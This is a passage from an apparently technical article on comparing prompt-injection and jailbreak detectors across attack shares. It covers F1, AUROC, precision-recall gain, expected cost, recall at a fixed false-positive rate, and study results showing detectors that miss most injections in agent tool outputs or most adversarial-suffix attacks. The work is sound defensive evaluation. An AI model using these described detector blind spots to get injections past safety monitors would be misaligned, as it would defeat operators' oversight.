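The ranking of real detectors can also change with the attack share. In the nearly balanced AgentDrift pool that Abbasi and colleagues used, AlignmentCheck with Llama has an F1 of 0.82 and the sequence detector has 0.79. Below an attack share of about 41%, the sequence detector has the higher F1, and at 2% it scores 0.35 while AlignmentCheck scores 0.13.

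The Fβ score generalizes F1 with a setting, β, that gives recall more weight as it increases (F1 is the case β = 1). On a medical-imaging leaderboard with 16 entries, Piérard and colleagues got 44 different rankings by varying β alone. They propose choosing β so that the ranking lies halfway between the ranking by precision and the ranking by recall. That is a reasonable compromise for a leaderboard, but the right β then depends on which entries are included and doesn't reflect how much errors harm an operator.

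Another possible remedy is to use a score that doesn't depend on the attack share. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) calls this property prevalence invariance and shows that macro recall has it, while accuracy, macro precision and macro F1 do not. With two classes, macro recall, also known as balanced accuracy, is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR. It is 0.925 for A, 0.875 for C and 0.798 for B.

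Balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy in a test with 50% attacks, so it ranks detectors as if half the units were attacked, whatever the actual share. It places C above B even when only 0.1% of units are attacked and C would raise about 200 false alarms per 1,000 units, compared with about 5 for B. The Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between a detector's verdicts and the true labels, is also commonly used for unbalanced data, but Baygin and colleagues found that it changes with prevalence. With 50% attacks, A scores 0.85 and B 0.65, but with 1% attacks, B scores higher, at 0.57 to A's 0.36.

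### Choosing by expected cost

An operator who can say how bad each error is doesn't need any of these scores. The expected cost per unit is

π·(1 − TPR)·(cost of a miss) + (1 − π)·FPR·(cost of a false alarm)

Replacing B with A avoids 0.30 misses per attacked unit and adds 0.045 false alarms per clean unit. A is therefore cheaper when

π·(cost of a miss) / ((1 − π)·(cost of a false alarm)) > 0.045/0.30 = 0.15

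If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the two detectors perform equally well when 13.0% of inputs are attacks, the same share as for accuracy. If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, that share falls to 0.3%. For an operator who faces 1% attacks, A is the better detector if a miss is worse than about 15 false alarms.

The same calculation works for C and for the two options that need no detector, flagging nothing and flagging everything. The table gives the range of weights for which each option does the least harm overall, where the weight is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss.

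| Attack share π | Flag nothing | B | A | C | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 0.008 | 0.008 to 0.15 | 0.15 to 3 | 3 to 16 | above 16 |
| 10% | below 0.08 | 0.08 to 1.4 | 1.4 to 27 | 27 to 144 | above 144 |
| 1% | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 15 | 15 to 300 | 300 to 1,600 | above 1,600 |
| 0.1% | below 8 | 8 to 150 | 150 to 3,000 | 3,000 to 16,000 | above 16,000 |

The detector with the higher F1 can be the worse choice. When 1% of inputs are attacks and a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, B has more than twice A's F1 but also about twice A's expected loss.

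The method's weak point is its cost figures. Few operators can put a number on a missed attack, and the cost of a false alarm isn't constant, because staff who get too many start to ignore real ones too. But a rough range is often enough. If a miss clearly costs 20 to 200 times as much as a false alarm, A is the right choice at a 1% attack share throughout that range.

### AUROC, average precision and precision gain

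Researchers who compare detectors without a particular operator in mind have no costs to use and often no single threshold. They usually summarize performance over all thresholds, but they disagree about how.

In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) favour precision-recall curves when positives are rare. They simulated classifiers on 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. Two classifiers had the same AUROC, 0.8, but one put many more positives at the very top of its ranking, and their precision-recall curves were clearly different. At a recall of 0.5, the classifier with fewer positives at the top raised 160 false alarms with 1,000 negatives and 1,600 with 10,000. Its precision fell from about 75% to about 25%, while its ROC curve stayed the same.

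At an FPR of 1%, the simulation's score distributions imply a recall of 0.32 for the classifier that is strong at the top and 0.04 for the other. Anyone who can tolerate few false alarms would want the first, but AUROC gives no reason to prefer it. The ROC curves cross at an FPR of about 28%, above which the other classifier has the higher recall.

Saito and Rehmsmeier also re-tested published programs that search for microRNA genes. On a set with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, RNAmicro had the highest AUROC (0.886, against 0.772 for MiRFinder), but MiRFinder's area under the precision-recall curve was about twice as large (0.106 against 0.054). These results show that equal AUROCs can go with very different precision among the top-scoring units, but not that areas under precision-recall curves can be compared between tests with different attack shares.

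McDermott and colleagues reject the general rule, which many researchers have drawn from such examples, that the area under the precision-recall curve is the better score for unbalanced data. They found 424 papers that make this claim. Of these, 167 cited no source, and 135 of the others cited only papers that don't make it. Because average precision gives extra weight to the top of the ranking, they recommend it when false positives are much more harmful than misses. They recommend AUROC when misses are more harmful or when nobody knows yet how the model will be used.

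They also show that average precision can favour one group of cases over another. In a simulation with two groups, 5% of the first and 1% of the second were positive. Repeatedly choosing the change that most improved average precision raised the AUROC for the first group and, in the more realistic version of the simulation, lowered it for the second. If a detector screens both emails and web pages, and attacks are more common in one of them, choosing changes this way could likewise improve detection there and worsen it in the other. The proof assumes well-calibrated scores and a large difference between the groups, and the results on real data were mixed where the groups differed little.

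The best threshold depends partly on how rare attacks are, because the cost formula multiplies the cost of a miss by π. If attacks become ten times rarer and the costs of each miss and false alarm stay the same, the threshold with the lowest expected cost becomes stricter, and performance among the top-scoring units matters more. An operator who faces an attack share of 0.1% may need a very strict threshold even if each miss costs far more than each false alarm.

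Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, criticize the precision-recall curve on different grounds. A detector that always raises an alarm has a precision of π and a recall of 1, so the level that a useful detector has to beat changes from test to test. They rescale both quantities against this baseline:

precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π)·precision)

recall gain = (recall − π) / ((1 − π)·recall)

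Precision gain and recall gain are each 1 for a perfect result and 0 when the original precision or recall equals π. Their average is the F1 gain, which rescales F1 in the same way. Flach and Kull also show that averaging F1 scores arithmetically, for example across several test sets, is unsound, but that F1 gains can be averaged this way.

The rescaling only partly solves the problem of different attack shares. Williams shows that precision gain simplifies to 1 − FPR/TPR, which doesn't contain π, but that recall gain still depends on it. As a result, A's F1 gain rises from 0.917 with 50% attacks to 0.972 with 1%, while its F1 falls. The ranking of A and B flips at 7.8%, as it does for F1, because the rescaling preserves the order within a test. With very rare positives, both gains approach 1, and Siblini and colleagues consider the area under the curve hardly usable.

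The choice between these summaries often changes which model ranks best. Flach and Kull compared 30 models on each of 886 classification tasks. The best model by ordinary precision-recall area differed from the best by their rescaled version in 24% of the tasks, and from the best by AUROC in 29%. In a similar comparison, Siblini and colleagues found the most disagreement on the few data sets with under 1% positives.

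### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

A simpler way to compare detectors is to set each one's threshold so that it flags the same small fraction of clean units, often 1%, and then compare recall. The result doesn't depend on the attack share. This method also prevents the flips described above, because when two detectors have the same FPR, the one with higher recall also has higher precision, F1 and accuracy and a lower expected cost, whatever the attack share and the costs.

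Two studies from late 2026 used this measure and found weaknesses that the usual scores did not show. The first, *Passing the Test You Trained On*, published in October, tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors on the tool outputs that an agent would read. It ran the correct tool calls for each task in two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without using a language model. It ran them first on clean data, so that the outputs were certain to be harmless, and then with planted injections. For comparison, it also used BIPIA, which places injections in emails, tables and answers about code.

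Attacks made up 67% of the BIPIA set, 42% of the AgentDojo set and 28% of the τ-bench set. F1 scores from the three would therefore not be comparable, but recall at an FPR of 1% is:

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
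| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |

The study used Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well detector rankings agreed between benchmarks. It was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and only 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, which is too low to distinguish from chance with fifteen detectors. Rankings by FPR at the default threshold were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between the agent benchmarks.

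Training data explains at least PIGuard's results. Its training set included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, though none of the attacks used in the test. The training set also included most of the attack instructions that the study planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the injections whose text was in its training set and 55.8% of the rest, so training on the text didn't help when the surrounding input was new.

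PIGuard's recall was 2.1%, even though its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.83. In November, Tehabsim and colleagues examined this kind of gap in four jailbreak detectors that use a language model's internal activations. They tested the detectors on four models and twelve families of attack, with thresholds set on prompts from real users. The detectors included MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, and a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. They also tested a baseline that uses only the text and flags improbable sequences of words or characters (high perplexity).

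| Protected model | Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean recall, 5% FPR | Mean recall, 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | MTK | 0.935 | 0.570 | 0.125 |
| Llama 2 | Linear probe | 0.950 | 0.705 | 0.363 |
| Llama 2 | Perplexity | 0.574 | 0.252 | 0.171 |
| Llama 3 | MTK | 0.962 | 0.742 | 0.174 |
| Llama 3 | Linear probe | 0.938 | 0.683 | 0.416 |
| Llama 3 | Perplexity | 0.595 | 0.233 | 0.160 |

On Llama 3, MTK has a higher AUROC and higher recall at 5% than the linear probe, but at 1% the probe's recall is more than twice MTK's. On Llama 2, the perplexity baseline's AUROC is barely better than random, but its recall at 1% is higher than MTK's. None of the four activation-based detectors had a mean recall above 0.416 at 1% on any model.

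The gap is widest for single attack families. SAA attacks add a specially chosen suffix to a harmful request. On Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 on these attacks but caught only 0.2% of them at an FPR of 5%. This can happen if the attacks score higher than most clean prompts but lower than the highest-scoring ones. For example, if every attack scored higher than 92% of clean prompts and lower than the other 8%, AUROC would be 0.92, but a threshold that only 5% of clean prompts exceed would miss every attack. Of the 16 combinations of detector and model, 11 had at least one sizeable family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a recall below 0.20.

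### What a fixed false-positive rate leaves out

Average recall depends on the mix of attacks. MTK's average recall of 0.742 on Llama 3 gives each of the twelve attack families equal weight. If half of all attacks were SAA attacks and the other families shared the rest equally, recall would be about 0.41. In the October study, some injections asked for an unrelated but harmless task. At an FPR of 1%, no detector caught more than 39% of these except PIGuard, which had been trained on BIPIA data.

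Improving detection of one attack family can also worsen detection of others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's reference prompts with SAA-style prompts. On Llama 3, recall for SAA rose from 0.002 to 1.000, while mean recall for the other eleven families fell from 0.785 to 0.727. Mean recall over all twelve rose by only 0.03, so reporting it alone would have hidden both changes.

The October study also chose each threshold on the same harmless outputs it used for testing, which it acknowledges favours the detectors. This makes the results unstable too, because 1% of AgentDojo's 585 harmless outputs is only about six. A few high-scoring harmless outputs determined the threshold for one of the study's two language-model judges, based on Llama 3.1, so its recall of 55.3% had a 95% interval from 26.6% to 75.2%.

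An FPR measured on single tool outputs also understates the share of tasks a detector interrupts. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo outputs, which would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

Finally, the chosen FPR may not suit the operator. The ranking of MTK and the probe reverses between 1% and 5% FPR, and neither level is strict enough for an operator who faces one attack in 10,000 inputs. Publishing the whole ROC curve, with the FPR on a logarithmic scale, lets readers pick their own level. Both studies also used only published attacks, so recall would probably be lower against an attacker who adapts to the detector.

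### How to compare two papers

Suppose detector A has a reported precision of 0.947 and a recall of 0.90 on a test set where 50% of inputs are attacks. In another paper, detector B has a reported precision of 0.548 and a recall of 0.60 on a test set where 1% are attacks. An operator who expects 2% of inputs to be attacks can compare the two detectors as follows.

1. Check that both papers count the same thing. The detection unit must match, and so must the treatment of failed attacks.

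2. Find recall and the FPR for each detector, solving for the FPR if the paper leaves it out. Here the FPRs are 0.05 and 0.005.

3. See whether one detector has both the higher recall and the lower FPR. If so, it is better at every attack share and no further calculation is necessary. A and B don't settle the matter this way.

4. If both papers publish ROC curves, compare recall at the highest FPR the operator can accept. This avoids a comparison between one detector at a strict threshold and another at a loose one.

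5. Otherwise, restate both results for the expected share and find the crossing. At 2%, precision is 0.27 for A and 0.71 for B, and F1 is 0.41 and 0.65. The detector with higher recall is cheaper if the cost of a miss, measured in false alarms, exceeds

   ((1 − π)/π) × (difference in FPR)/(difference in recall)

   which is 49 × 0.045/0.30, or about 7. An operator who would accept more than seven false alarms to avoid one miss should choose A, despite its lower F1.

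6. Repeat the calculation at the ends of the confidence intervals. If B's FPR comes from five false alarms on 1,000 clean units, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.002 to 0.012. B's precision at 2% could then be as low as 0.51 or as high as 0.88, but the crossing only moves between about 6 and 8. The choice between A and B is therefore more certain than B's precision.

Sometimes the papers don't contain enough information to compare the detectors. An F1 or accuracy alone doesn't determine recall and the FPR, even if the attack share is known. Average precision can't be restated for a different attack share without the curve behind it. A test without clean units can't measure false alarms. AUROCs from two papers don't depend on the attack share, but they don't show how the detectors perform at a strict threshold.

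Different test data are a more serious obstacle, because no formula corrects for them. At an FPR of 1%, PIGuard catches 95.1% of injections on BIPIA, more than Horizon-Labs does. On AgentDojo, Horizon-Labs catches 82.2%, about 40 times as many as PIGuard. If one paper had reported only PIGuard's BIPIA result and another only Horizon-Labs' AgentDojo result, a reader would rank PIGuard first without learning that the order reverses on AgentDojo. When two papers use different attacks or different clean inputs, the operator has to run both detectors on the same data, preferably with clean inputs from the system that the detector will protect.
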